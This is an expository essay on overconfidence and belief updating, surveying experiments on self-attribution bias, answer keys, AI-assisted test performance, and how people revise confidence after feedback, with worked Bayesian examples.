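The odds refer to a trader being able, and *γ* (gamma) measures the extra credit. A trader with a *γ* of 1 is an ordinary Bayesian.

Suppose able traders gain on 60% of trades and weak traders on 50%. The likelihood ratio for being able rather than weak is then 1.2 for a gain and 0.8 for a loss. The next table shows the beliefs of two traders who start from even odds and have typical results over ten trades.

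| | Gains | Losses | Belief in being able if *γ* = 1 | Belief if *γ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak trader | 5 | 5 | 45% | 86% |
| Able trader | 6 | 4 | 55% | 93% |

With the bias, both traders become confident, and the weak one is nearly as confident as the able one. More trades would not correct the weak trader's belief. Each pair of one gain and one loss should multiply the odds of being able by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, but with the bias it multiplies them by 1.5 × 0.96 = 1.44. With any *γ* above about 1.04, this trader would become more certain of being able as the trades accumulated.

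The bias has to be much stronger where results are clearer. If an able person succeeded 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, as Peter and Joan did on test questions, *γ* would have to exceed about 7 to keep the weak person from eventually learning their true ability. Financial markets are noisy, so a small bias can do a lot of harm there.

In Gervais and Odean's model, traders' overconfidence tends to grow early in their careers and shrink later, as experience teaches them how able they are. Deaves, Lüders and Schröder looked for these effects in a survey of stock market forecasters in *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (2005). They described the forecasters as "egregiously overconfident", and reported that successful ones became more overconfident and that the more experienced had "learned to be overconfident". They took this as support for the model.

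However, a rational forecaster would also become more confident after a success. To find self-attribution bias, researchers have to check whether people react more to successes than to failures. In the 2010 published version of their paper, Deaves, Lüders and Schröder reported that forecasters widened the ranges around their forecasts after failure as much as they narrowed them after success, which they called a degree of rational learning. Experience still made overconfidence worse, but mainly because the forecasters' knowledge had deteriorated.

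Equal reactions to success and failure are evidence against self-attribution bias, but they are not necessarily rational. Suppose a forecaster wants each range to contain the true result 90% of the time. If the forecaster narrows the range by one step after each success and widens it by one step after each failure, the range will settle at a width that contains the result only about half the time. To reach 90%, the forecaster would have to widen the range nine times as much after a failure as they narrow it after a success. Forecasters who treat good and bad news alike can therefore remain badly overprecise.

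The survey is also an indirect test of Gervais and Odean's idea, because a range shows how sure someone is of one forecast, while their model is about how able traders think they are. Forecasters do not win or lose money on their survey answers, so they may have less reason to take credit for being right.

Investors can also get a flattering record by selling mostly shares that have risen. Suppose Clare buys ten shares, and five rise and five fall. She sells four that have risen and one that has fallen, and keeps the rest. If she judges herself by her sales, she has made a profit four times out of five, although only half the shares she chose rose. Unlike Joan's rejected applicants, the fallen shares she kept are still visible in her account, but she may not count them as failures.

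Deaves, Lei and Schröder (2015), in *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, compared forecasters of different ability using a panel of German stock market forecasters run by the research institute ZEW. Weak forecasters tended to make more extreme forecasts, and their ranges were less likely to contain the true result. Their ranges could miss more often even if they were only as sure of themselves as strong forecasters, because when two forecasters give equally wide ranges, the one whose forecasts are further off will miss more often.

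Past results did contain some information about ability. Deaves and colleagues improved the survey's predictions somewhat by leaving out forecasters who had recently been inaccurate. Leaving out those who had tended to make extreme forecasts also helped.

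## Success that comes from outside help

People who see all their results and count their failures fairly can still learn little about their ability if someone or something else did part of the work. For example, a student may solve a problem largely because of a hint, or finish a test with the answer key in view.

Suppose Clare, who has either Joan's ability or Peter's, answers five test questions with hints that let a person solve 80% of the questions they would otherwise miss. Joan would solve 30% of the questions alone, so with hints she solves 30% + 0.8 × 70%, or 86%. Peter goes from 80% to 96%. The likelihood ratio of a solved question in favor of Peter's ability is 2.7 without hints but only about 1.1 with them. If Clare starts from even odds and solves all five, she should put her chance of having Peter's ability at 63%. If she ignores the hints, she will put it at 99%. Someone with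 Joan's ability could easily become overconfident this way, because she will solve all five almost half the time with hints, compared with about once in 400 attempts without them.

### Answer keys and hints

In 2011, researchers gave college students a short test of general knowledge and intelligence, and let some of them look at the answer key. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, the students with the key scored higher and predicted higher scores for themselves on a hypothetical future test than the other students did.

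*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015) followed people over several tests after they had used an answer key. The Yale Daily News reported that participants predicted significantly higher scores on a second test, without a key, than they achieved. Their predictions matched their results only after two more tests without a key. Chance and colleagues call this self-deception, because participants who credited the key for their earlier score would have to admit to themselves that they had cheated.

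People can misjudge how much they owe to hints. *Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) reports eight experiments with 2,440 people from Mechanical Turk. Four tested memory for general facts or particular episodes, and four tested problem solving. People judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to receive it.

A likely reason is that delay and choice let people see what they can do alone. If the hints are on the screen from the start, Joan will solve four or five questions out of five and never find out which ones she needed help with. If each hint appears after a minute, she will have been stuck on three or four of the questions, which is good evidence of low ability even if she then solves them with the hint. Having to ask for hints gives her similar evidence, because she can remember how often she asked. If this explanation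 is right, a delay should do little good for people who wait for the hint without trying.

### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

A chatbot can do much more of the work than a hint can. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024, published in a journal in 2026 under a different title), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 problems from the American law school admission test. Each problem appeared next to a ChatGPT window, and participants had to use ChatGPT at least once per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score at the end.

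Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that people who used ChatGPT on a test scored about 13, roughly three points more than a norm group that had worked without AI, but thought they had scored about 17. Jansen and colleagues' unaided participants scored 9.5 on a similar 20-question test and thought they had scored 10.9. The ChatGPT users scored about 3.5 points higher than these participants but estimated their scores about 6 points higher.

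A second study, with 452 people, included a group that worked without AI. Participants earned a bonus if their estimate matched their score. The AI users again did better than the unaided group and again overestimated themselves even with the bonus, so carelessness probably did not cause the error. The lowest scorers in the unaided group overestimated most, as usual, but Dolan reports that low and high scorers among the AI users overestimated by similar amounts.

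The AI users also had little error sensitivity. Fernandes and colleagues measured it with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The participants' values were low because they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

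Most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and often just pasted the question in and accepted the answer, according to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from a Finnish research institute. Someone who does this is estimating ChatGPT's score, and an estimate of 17 out of 20 means trusting it to be right 85% of the time. So the participants may have misjudged ChatGPT more than themselves. ChatGPT alone scored higher than the average participant, so some of them must have rejected good answers. The experiments used a version of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier. With a system that got 19 right, someone who copied every answer and guessed 17 would underestimate their score.

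Participants who knew more about AI technology were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. Long explanations from a chatbot may also inflate confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of this research, cites an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made people more confident in the chatbot's answers but no better at telling which were right.

### What vanished

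Fernandes and colleagues used a computational model to study how accurately individuals judged themselves, and concluded that the Dunning-Kruger pattern "ceased to exist" when people used AI. Their model probably builds on one by Jansen and colleagues, which tests whether low scorers misjudge their own answers more often than high scorers do.

Such a model can show no extra blindness among low scorers even when they overestimate by more points than everyone else. Dolan makes the stronger claim that the low scorers overestimated by no more than the others.

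The difference matters for whether AI users were equally confident. Suppose two people use AI and score 10 and 16, and that their average estimate is 17, four points too high. Their estimates could still relate to their scores in several ways:

| | Estimate of the person who scored 10 | Estimate of the person who scored 16 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal overestimation | 14 | 20 | +4 and +4 |
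| Estimates rise half as fast as scores | 15.5 | 18.5 | +5.5 and +2.5 |
| Equal confidence | 17 | 17 | +7 and +1 |

People with different scores cannot be equally confident if they overestimate themselves by the same amount. If everyone overestimates by four points, someone who scores six points higher than another person is also six points more confident. Koch nevertheless depicts AI users' self-assessments as nearly the same across skill levels, and treats the disappearance of the Dunning-Kruger pattern as evidence for this.

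Dolan's account fits the first row better, though not perfectly, since nobody who scored 17 or more could overestimate by four points on a 20-point scale. Estimates also seem unlikely to have risen as much as scores, because people could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Either way, the study gives no clear evidence that weak and strong AI users were equally confident.

### With the tool and without it

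Fernandes and colleagues asked people only about their score with ChatGPT. Someone who thinks they scored 17 with it may not think they could score 17 alone. To find out whether people credit their own ability for the score, researchers have to ask them how well they would do without the tool.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) studied 704 people who practised fractions. Some worked alone, and others had a chatbot that gave complete answers only when they asked for them. After ten practice problems, everyone predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without help. On average, people who had practised alone underestimated their scores by 0.93 problems, and people who had used an ordinary version of the chatbot underestimated theirs by 0.53. The difference between the two groups was not significant.

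These figures imply that the chatbot group predicted about 3.2 correct answers and the unaided group about 3.0, while the chatbot group did slightly worse (3.7 against 3.9). At most, the chatbot inflated people's predictions by a fraction of a question. Several features of the experiment should help people judge their ability accurately. Participants saw the right answer after every practice problem, knew that the test would be unaided and got help only if they asked for it. Only 39% of the chatbot group requested a complete answer.

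In *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, Ballotti (2026) had students practise after a statistics lecture with constant, delayed or no access to AI, then predict their score on an unaided test. Students with constant access predicted lower scores than those with no AI, and students with delayed access did not differ significantly from the no-AI group. Ballotti found no sign of the overconfidence that Fisher and Oppenheimer had reported. Practising with AI lowered students' test scores, so the constant-access group's lower predictions were in the right direction. Delaying access did not significantly improve learning. (The dissertation's summary also mentions small positive effects of AI practice on both predictions and learning, which are hard to reconcile with its other results.)

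*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. Participants completed three games. In the first, 111 people could ask an AI coach that knew the best next move, while 100 others played alone. Everyone played the other two games alone, and rated how successful they had been on a scale from 1 to 7.

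| | Had the AI coach in game one | Never had a coach |
|---|---|---|
| Discs held at the end of game one (of 64) | 27.3 | 21.5 |
| Self-rated success in game one | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Self-rated success in the unaided games | 2.95 | 2.51 |

In the unaided games, people who had used the coach held only 0.25 more discs on average than the others, a difference well within chance, but they rated their success significantly higher. Some confidence from the first game may have carried over. The others may also have been discouraged by their poor first game and rated themselves too harshly, in which case the coach did not make anyone overconfident. The correlation between self-rated success and discs held was about the same in both groups (0.41 and 0.43), so the coach seems to have raised people's ratings in general without weakening their link to results.

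Success with the coach was evidence of low unaided ability. Of the 97 people who finished all three games, 56 did well in the unaided games, and 11 of those (20%) had won or drawn the first game, when the coach was available. Of the 41 who did badly unaided, 18 (44%) had won or drawn the first game. The likelihood ratio for doing well unaided, given a win or draw in the first game, was therefore about 0.45. A player who had thought they were equally likely to do well or badly alone should have lowered their estimate of doing well to about 31% after that result.

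The reason seems to be that people who asked the coach for moves did better in the first game and worse in the others. One player typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, narrowly won, and rated their success at 6 out of 7. Without the coach, they averaged 24 discs and rated their success at 1. Another player discussed general principles with the coach, lost badly, and rated their success at 2. They then tied for the best unaided score and rated their success at 5. Li and colleagues chose these players as extreme cases, but both noticed how their results had changed. Before the coach was gone, nobody asked them how well they expected to do alone.

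Koch describes a field experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave AI tutors to some of 994 school students. Those with an unrestricted version did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on later tests taken without it. The students seem not to have noticed this decline, according to Maier and colleagues.

### Feeling that one has learned

People seem to overrate the benefits of AI more when the question is vague. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) found that participants with access to a chatbot felt they had learned more than those without it, even after controlling for improvement in test scores. The difference was about a third of a point on a five-point scale and was barely significant (*p* = 0.044). Because a before-and-after test measures learning imperfectly, some of this difference could reflect real learning if the chatbot did help.

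In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared three ways of working with a chatbot. Students who used a standard chatbot had a strong sense of understanding but the least measured learning. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest learning gains. A version built around "future-self explanations" took more effort but brought students' sense of understanding closest to their actual understanding.

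People may be more likely to answer these questions wrongly than Maier and colleagues' question about six fraction problems. Someone asked how much they understood may think of how smoothly the session went, while someone asked how many problems they will solve alone has to imagine working without the chatbot. Testing this would require asking the same people both questions.

Higher confidence after using AI can also be justified, because AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI. The AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and still had the advantage a week later.

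Fisman and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias*, registered a field experiment on how AI changes people's view of their own competence. They planned to run it on 7 and 8 April 2026 with about 400 students in 22 class sections, with each section assigned to work with AI, work with other people or serve as a control. Comparing the first two groups should show whether AI inflates perceived competence more than ordinary help does. The registration gives no results. With only about seven sections per group, differences between classes could hide a modest effect.

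### When help makes scores more alike

AI might bring people's confidence closer together by bringing their scores closer together. Suppose that on a 20-question test, Joan would average 6 alone and Peter 16. If both take 80% of their answers from a tool that is right 70% of the time, and answer the rest themselves, Joan will average 12.4 and Peter 14.4. If both expect about 13, they are nearly equally confident and nearly right. They would be badly wrong only if they expected the same scores without the tool.

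Koch similarly argues that AI evens out the quality of people's work and so gives weak and strong users the same reason to feel confident. Maier and colleagues' practice scores fit this, but the effect was small. With the ordinary chatbot, the average score rose from 68% to 77% and the standard deviation fell from 28 to 24 points. In Othello, however, people fell into two clusters, one that did well with the coach and one that did badly.

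More similar scores would not make low and high scorers overestimate by the same amount. Even if everyone copied the tool's answers and expected the same score, the tool could by chance make more mistakes for some users than for others. Those users would score lower and so overestimate more, which is the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern. Luck produces the same pattern among students of equal ability.

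If the tool gives everyone the same answers, luck can't make their scores differ in this way. Scores will then differ only because some people reject its advice, and there may be too few very low or very high scores to show a pattern.

This is a problem for the model-based result. Jansen and colleagues needed thousands of people to detect that low scorers are slightly worse at judging their own performance. Fernandes and colleagues had 246 AI users in their first study, and only some of the 452 people in their second used AI. If AI also drew scores towards the middle, they could easily have missed a small effect. The unaided group in their second study did show the usual pattern, so sample size cannot be the whole explanation, but unaided scores probably varied more, which would make the pattern easier to detect.

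The word "skill" is also misleading here, because Fernandes and colleagues sorted AI users by their scores with ChatGPT. A poor reasoner who copied everything could score higher than a good reasoner who rejected correct advice. A separate test without AI would let researchers sort people by their own ability and then compare their confidence in their scores with ChatGPT and in how they would do without it.

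## How people revise their confidence after reliable feedback

Someone who scores well with a chatbot's help can't easily tell how much of the score reflects their own ability. In another group of experiments, economists removed this uncertainty by telling people exactly how often their feedback is right. Researchers can then use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should believe after the feedback and compare it with what the person reports.

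### The standard experiment

In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2011), Mobius, Niederle and colleagues gave 1,058 university students an online intelligence quiz with a four-minute limit. The students estimated their chance of having scored in the top half of everyone who took the same version. They then received four reports, one at a time, each placing them in the top or bottom half. They knew that each report had a 75% chance of being right, and they gave a new estimate after each one.

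Students could win $3 for estimating honestly. They named the chance of winning, for example 60%, that would make a lottery exactly as attractive as a bet that they had scored in the top half. The computer then drew a lottery at random. If it offered a better chance than the one they had named, they played it, and otherwise they won if they had scored in the top half. Someone who exaggerates will sometimes miss a lottery that is better than the bet. People who enjoy betting on themselves may exaggerate anyway, as Benoît and colleagues found, but that should raise their estimates both before and after a report, so it matters less for revisions.

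Suppose Joan gives herself a 60% chance of being in the top half, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and then receives a "bottom" report. The report had a 25% chance of appearing if she is in the top half and a 75% chance if she isn't, so its likelihood ratio is one third. Her odds should fall to 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33%. After a "top" report they should rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

Students in this experiment moved only about a third as far. Each report should have multiplied or divided their odds by 3. On average, they multiplied them by about 1.5 after good news and divided them by about 1.4 after bad news. A student with Joan's starting belief would therefore end up as follows:

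| | After a "top" report | After a "bottom" report |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 82% | 33% |
| Typical student | 69% | 52% |

### Small steps, no steps and wrong steps

Students reacted to the reports in very different ways. After each report, about 36% repeated their previous estimate, and 16% never changed theirs. The share who moved in the wrong direction, for example by becoming more confident after bad news, fell from 13% after the first report to 7% after the last. Mobius and colleagues excluded students who never revised their estimate, or who ever revised it in the wrong direction, from their main analysis, which reduced the sample to 656. With everyone included, the average revision falls to about a quarter of the correct size.

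In *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018) gave 297 students at Aarhus University in Denmark three tests, on patterns, anagrams and sums. After each test, the students saw six coloured balls, and each ball's colour had a 70% chance of correctly showing whether they had scored in the top or bottom half. Students left their confidence unchanged after about a quarter of the balls and revised it in the wrong direction after about a tenth.

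Students in Aarhus also changed their confidence by about the same number of percentage points whatever they had believed before, though under Bayes' rule they should have moved more when they were uncertain than when they were confident. With a 70% reliable signal, good news should raise someone's confidence from 50% to 70%, but from 90% to only about 95%. Students who were conservative on one test tended to be conservative on the others, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.37.

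People may revise their confidence too little because they don't quite trust the stated reliability of the reports. Someone who treated the 75% reliable reports as only 60% reliable would multiply or divide their odds by 1.5, close to what students did. Mobius and colleagues think pride is a better explanation. Students who did well on the quiz revised just as cautiously as those who did badly, which suggests that reasoning skill doesn't explain the caution. A month later, some of the students estimated a robot's chance of being in the top half from the same kind of report, and they reacted about twice as strongly as they had to reports about themselves.

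That comparison rests on only about 20 people, because it leaves out those who had never revised their confidence or had revised it in the wrong direction. Among all 60 or so who saw the same sequence of reports both times, the difference disappeared. Buser and colleagues found that students were more conservative on tests that mattered more for their field of study, but the effect was barely significant.

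### An experiment without conservatism

In *An Unlucky Feeling* (2011), Grossman and Owens gave people ten-question quizzes, then told them a number equal to their score plus a random error from −2 to 2 points, with every error equally likely. Most people revised their beliefs about as much as Bayes' rule requires.

The form of the feedback may explain why, since ruling out impossible scores is much easier than working out how much to revise a belief after a report that is 75% reliable. Suppose Clare thinks she scored 5, 6, 7 or 8, with equal probability, and receives the number 4. Her score must lie between 2 and 6, so she can rule out 7 and 8 and split her belief between 5 and 6.

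People whose estimates were furthest off still did not fully accept the feedback. In 12 of the 90 sets of estimates that people made of their own scores, they had ruled out every score that the feedback allowed, and all 12 were too high. These people had scored 3.25 on average but thought they had scored 6.4. Given the feedback, their scores could be no higher than about 4.4 on average, but their revised estimates averaged 4.75.

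### Students preparing for a real exam

Franco (2026), in *The Value of a Signal*, followed students in Colombia who were practising for a university entrance exam. The students spread 12 tokens over the four quarters of the score distribution to show where they thought they stood, both before and after seeing their result on each practice test. All of them learned their score, and a randomly chosen group also learned whether it was above the median.

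Franco reports that students updated by about 70% of the Bayesian benchmark, but this figure does not measure how much they changed their beliefs. Suppose Clare puts six tokens on the top quarter, three on the second and three on the bottom half, and then learns that she is above the median. Under Bayes' rule, she should move the last three tokens up and keep the ratio between the top two quarters at two to one. Franco's test checks only that ratio, so Clare would count as perfectly Bayesian even if she ignored the news and left every token where it was.

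Franco compared students who saw only their score with students who were also told which half of the group they were in. Among students above the median, those who were told rated their chance of being in the top half about 11 percentage points higher in maths, and 16 points higher in reading, than those who saw only their score. Among students below the median, the extra information made no difference. They may have already inferred from a low score that they were in the bottom half, or they may have disregarded the information.

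### Does good news count for more?

If people react more strongly to good news than to bad, even balanced feedback will make them more confident. In Mobius and colleagues' experiment, 224 students received two "top" and two "bottom" reports, which cancel out, and their confidence rose by 4.8 points on average. Overall, students revised their confidence about 15% more after good news than after bad.

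Buser and colleagues found the same asymmetry at first, but it disappeared when they left out tests on which a student had revised their estimate in the wrong direction. Such revisions were about twice as common after bad news as after good. Leaving them out makes sense if they are slips, but slips should be about equally common after both kinds of news. If some people raise their estimate after bad news to protect their pride, leaving out those tests removes part of the bias. But students also failed to react to good news more often than to bad, which pride does not explain.

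Other experiments also have conflicting results. In *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, Kozakiewicz (2024) reports that some found people give more weight to good news, some found no difference, and two found people give more weight to bad news. The experiments differ in several design features that could affect the results.

How people revise their confidence depends partly on how much they care about the result. In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information* (2022), Drobner and Goerg had 419 people take an intelligence test. A random half then read an article arguing that such tests predict success in life, and the others read one arguing that they do not measure intelligence well. Everyone then received two reports on how they had done, each with a two-thirds chance of being right. People who had read that the tests mattered ended up 4.8 points more confident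 of being in the top half, and only they gave good news more weight than bad. Since both groups had taken the same test and given their first estimates before reading anything, this is good evidence that pride affects how people respond to feedback.

The bias may also depend on when people expect to learn the truth. Drobner found in one experiment that it disappears when they expect to learn it immediately. People who will soon find out have little to gain from a pleasant belief. In a later experiment, Drobner and Goerg therefore told people that they would never learn their true position.

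Kozakiewicz thinks that learning whether one ranks in the top or bottom half may also be too mild to provoke much reaction, so she used ten ranks. Each participant saw a number drawn from one of two boxes and judged which box it came from. One box held the numbers 1 to 10, and in the other every ball showed the participant's own rank. Someone who had given rank 3 a 20% chance, and then saw a 3, should put the chance that it came from the second box at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. People rated the three best numbers as about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to have come from that box. Another group judged the same numbers as hypothetical cases and showed no such preference.

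The measured bias toward good news would slow a weak performer's learning but not stop it. If reports are right 75% of the time, good news would have to count three times as much as bad to keep someone in the bottom half from eventually finding out that they rank there. In Mobius and colleagues' data, it counted about 1.2 times as much. A small bias matters more when feedback is noisier, as with Gervais and Odean's traders. If the reports were right only 55% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2 would be enough to keep that person from finding out.

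### Why inflated confidence survives honest feedback

Bayes' rule adds new evidence to old beliefs, without checking whether the old beliefs were justified. If people start out too confident, correct updating reduces the error gradually. Suppose that everyone in a group starts out 60% sure of being in the top half, whether they are or not, and receives four reports that are right 75% of the time. The table shows what they would believe on average afterwards:

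| | People in the top half | People in the bottom half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reports | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After, using Bayes' rule | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| After, moving a third as far | 74% | 42% | 58% |
| After, moving a third as far and favouring good news | 77% | 46% | 61% |

The last row uses the step sizes that Mobius and colleagues measured. Even perfect reasoners remain slightly overconfident as a group, since only half of them can be in the top half. People who update conservatively and favour good news end up a little more confident than they began. Reliable feedback still separates the confidence of people who started out equally confident, but by 31 points instead of 60. A person in the bottom half would typically need about 5 reports to go from 60% down to 10% with Bayes' rule, and about 18 with the measured steps.

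Mobius and colleagues' data also show what happens to confidence that comes from an illusory signal. Their quiz had nine versions of very different difficulty. As in Barron and Gravert's experiment, students competed only with others who took the same version, but those who got a hard one still became less confident. The researchers used the differences between versions to measure how much of an earlier belief remains after each report, and got about 0.96, where 1 means that it carries over completely. Bayes' rule would carry it over completely, so the students were right to build on their previous estimate, but they had no way to remove the part that came from the difficulty of the quiz.

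Grossman and Owens traced most of the overconfidence in their experiment to people's inflated initial beliefs about their scores. Before the quiz, people overestimated their scores by 1.40 points out of 10. They overestimated by 1.14 points after taking it and by 0.67 after the feedback. On average, they thought bad luck had lowered their feedback by 0.65 points, though they knew the errors were random. For most of them, this was a reasonable inference from what they already believed, since someone fairly sure they scored 7 should suspect bad luck when they see a 5.

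People who estimated a stranger's score from the same kind of feedback ended up almost exactly right on average.

Feedback on one quiz did little to improve people's estimates for the next. After feedback on the first quiz, they overestimated their scores by about 0.7 points, and before a second quiz of the same kind, they overestimated by 1.2. Grossman and Owens suggest that people use feedback to correct their view of a particular performance more than their view of the ability behind it. Some of this caution is justified, because one short quiz with noisy feedback is limited evidence of ability. But people who estimated other people's scores did not overestimate them on the second quiz.

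### Being sure for no good reason

Some people resist feedback because they feel sure of what they already believe. In the experiment with black and white squares, Chan and colleagues also let students see some grids for up to 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares, instead of a quarter of a second. After each estimate, students saw the result of a test that identified the colour of the chosen square correctly either 60% or 80% of the time.

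The students' certainty about their count should not have affected how much they revised their beliefs. Suppose Clare thinks that a grid has either 60 or 80 white squares out of 100, with equal probability, while Peter has counted exactly 70. Both should think a random square has a 70% chance of being white, and both should revise that estimate equally after the same report. In the experiment, students gave more weight to their earlier belief and less to the report when they had seen the grid for longer. All students did the quick version first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. If people treat beliefs about themselves in the same way, someone who has felt for years that they have a 70% chance of being above average will revise less than someone who arrived at 70% a minute ago, even when both should revise equally.

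When people estimate a quantity, as in Moore and Healy's formula, how sure they are should affect how much they revise their estimate, so overprecise people, who are too sure of their estimates, will give them too much weight. *When Confidence Limits Attention*, an article by the Berlin School of Economics, describes an experiment in which German adults guessed the average age of people in old photographs and estimated how far off they were. Those who most underestimated their errors revised their guesses least after seeing some of the real ages. Feedback reduced this overprecision, at least in the short run.

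People who react too little to reliable evidence can still react too much to unreliable evidence. Chan and colleagues cite research in which people reacted too little to signals that were right more than 60% of the time and too much to signals that were right less often. Mobius and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result. Solving a warm-up question or passing an easy stage is a weak signal of this kind. People can therefore gain too much confidence from a string of nearly uninformative successes, then lose too little of it when a reliable report contradicts them.

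### Do weak performers learn that they are weak?

In Mobius and colleagues' experiment, weak and strong students reacted to feedback in the same way, so feedback should gradually widen the gap in confidence between them. It did in Aarhus, where students' actual rank explained between 14% and 30% of the variation in their confidence before any feedback, depending on the test. After six signals, it explained 7 to 9 percentage points more.

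*Are the unskilled doomed to remain unaware?* (Ryvkin, Krajč and Ortmann, 2012) examines how far feedback reduces the overconfidence of weak performers, in one study in a natural setting and another under controlled conditions. The working paper *How to undo biased self-assessments* (Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin, 2009) describes a field and a laboratory experiment in which the self-assessments of the unskilled improved most. The unskilled also had the most room to improve, and regression to the mean may account for some of the change. In the field experiment, students judged themselves more accurately even before they got their midterm results, so experience of the course must have helped as well.

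Studies that follow students through a whole course are less encouraging. Osterhage (2021), in *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback*, had 341 biology students predict their scores on four exams. Before each exam, they could take a practice test that showed them their score. On the first exam, students who took the practice test overestimated their score by 6.6 percentage points on average, and the others by 10.0. But in the lowest-scoring quarter, students who took it predicted their scores no better than those who didn't. Practice scores were more closely related to exam scores than to students' predictions, so students made too little use of them.

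The lowest-scoring quarter of students became less overconfident as the term went on, whether or not they took practice tests. Osterhage regrouped students for each exam, so this quarter contained different people each time, including some who simply had a bad day. Students also chose whether to take the practice tests, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

In *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester*, Karaca, Geraci and colleagues (2023) sorted 176 psychology students by their average over four exams, which kept the groups the same from exam to exam. Low performers predicted grades that were too high throughout the term. They were about as sure of their predictions at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that they still believed them and were not just stating a hope. Students as a whole became somewhat more accurate,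 but in the larger of the two courses this was because their scores rose closer to their predictions.

A randomised experiment in Mexico City gives the clearest evidence about weak students. Bobba and Frisancho (2020), in *Self-Perceptions about Academic Achievement*, gave a mock high school entrance exam to 2,544 students in 90 schools and told students in 44 of the schools how they had done. Students showed what scores they expected by distributing 20 beans across score ranges on a card. The mock exam was a good signal of performance on the real one, with a correlation of 0.82 between the scores.

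Before the mock exam, weak students were both more overconfident and less certain than strong ones. Telling students their score halved the influence of their earlier beliefs and led them to put 17 percentage points more probability on the range containing that score. But students with the lowest scores adjusted their beliefs only partly, and so kept more of their original error than strong students did. Their uncertainty should have had the opposite effect, because uncertain people have more reason to rely on new information.

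People can also accept that they are weak and still expect too much of their next attempt. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, asked members of a competitive bridge club to predict their result before each session over two months. The players knew how they ranked against each other, remembered their past results without bias and received their scores after every session. They still overestimated how well they would do, and the weaker players overestimated most. Simons suggests that they kept expecting to do better than they had before.

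This may also explain why students remain overconfident, since they can tell themselves that they will study harder for the next exam. Predictions of future results are therefore a poor measure of whether people have learned from feedback. Asking students how they rank, how they did last time and how they expect to do next time would show which of these beliefs did not change.

Outside experiments, people can also avoid feedback. After the four reports, Mobius and colleagues offered to sell students the truth about which half they were in, and about 9% would have paid to avoid finding out. Less confident students were more likely to avoid this information. People who suspect that they are weak may stop seeking feedback before the suspicion becomes a firm belief.

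### Learning the wrong lesson

People who receive bad news can protect their self-image by changing other beliefs. In Drobner and Goerg's experiment, people who happened to receive more bad reports rated the intelligence test as less important and said they had tried less hard. Because the errors in the reports were random, the reports must have caused these differences.

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows mathematically that learning from results can lead an overconfident person to make worse decisions with each new result. In the model, the person's results depend on both their ability and an unknown outside circumstance. They learn about the circumstance from their results and use what they learn to decide what to do next.

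Suppose Joan manages a team and decides how many hours of work to delegate to it. The results follow this formula:

output = Joan's ability + team quality × hours delegated − hours² / 2

The last term is the output lost to coordinating the work, and output is highest when the number of hours equals the team's quality. Joan's ability is 20, but she is certain that it is 44. The team's quality is 10, which she guesses correctly at first, so she delegates 10 hours. She expects an output of 44 + 100 − 50 = 94 but gets only 70.

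Joan does not doubt herself, so she looks for the team quality that would explain an output of 70, and arrives at 7.6. She then delegates 7.6 hours, which is too few, and the cycle continues:

| Round | Team quality Joan believes in, and hours she delegates | Output she expects | Output she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94 | 70 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 72.9 | 67.1 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| Eventually | 6 | 62 | 62 |

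In the end, Joan's results match her expectations exactly, so she has no reason to reconsider. Her output is 8 points lower than if she had never tried to learn about the team. Her mistake grows because she blames the same 24-point shortfall on fewer and fewer hours of work, which makes the team look worse each time.

Underconfidence does much less harm. If Joan's ability were 44 and she thought it was 20, she would credit the team with the extra output and delegate more. Delegating more would spread the same 24-point error over more hours, so her estimate of the team would settle at 12 instead of 10. Her output would fall only from 94 to 92. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* describes this kind of error as self-limiting.

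Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about the outside circumstance, and that letting them gather more information sometimes made their beliefs worse. But the theory assumes that people never revise their view of themselves. Most participants in the other experiments did, though often too little, and someone in Joan's position who did so would blame the team for less of the shortfall. The danger is greatest when people are certain of their ability and their results also depend on something they know less about.

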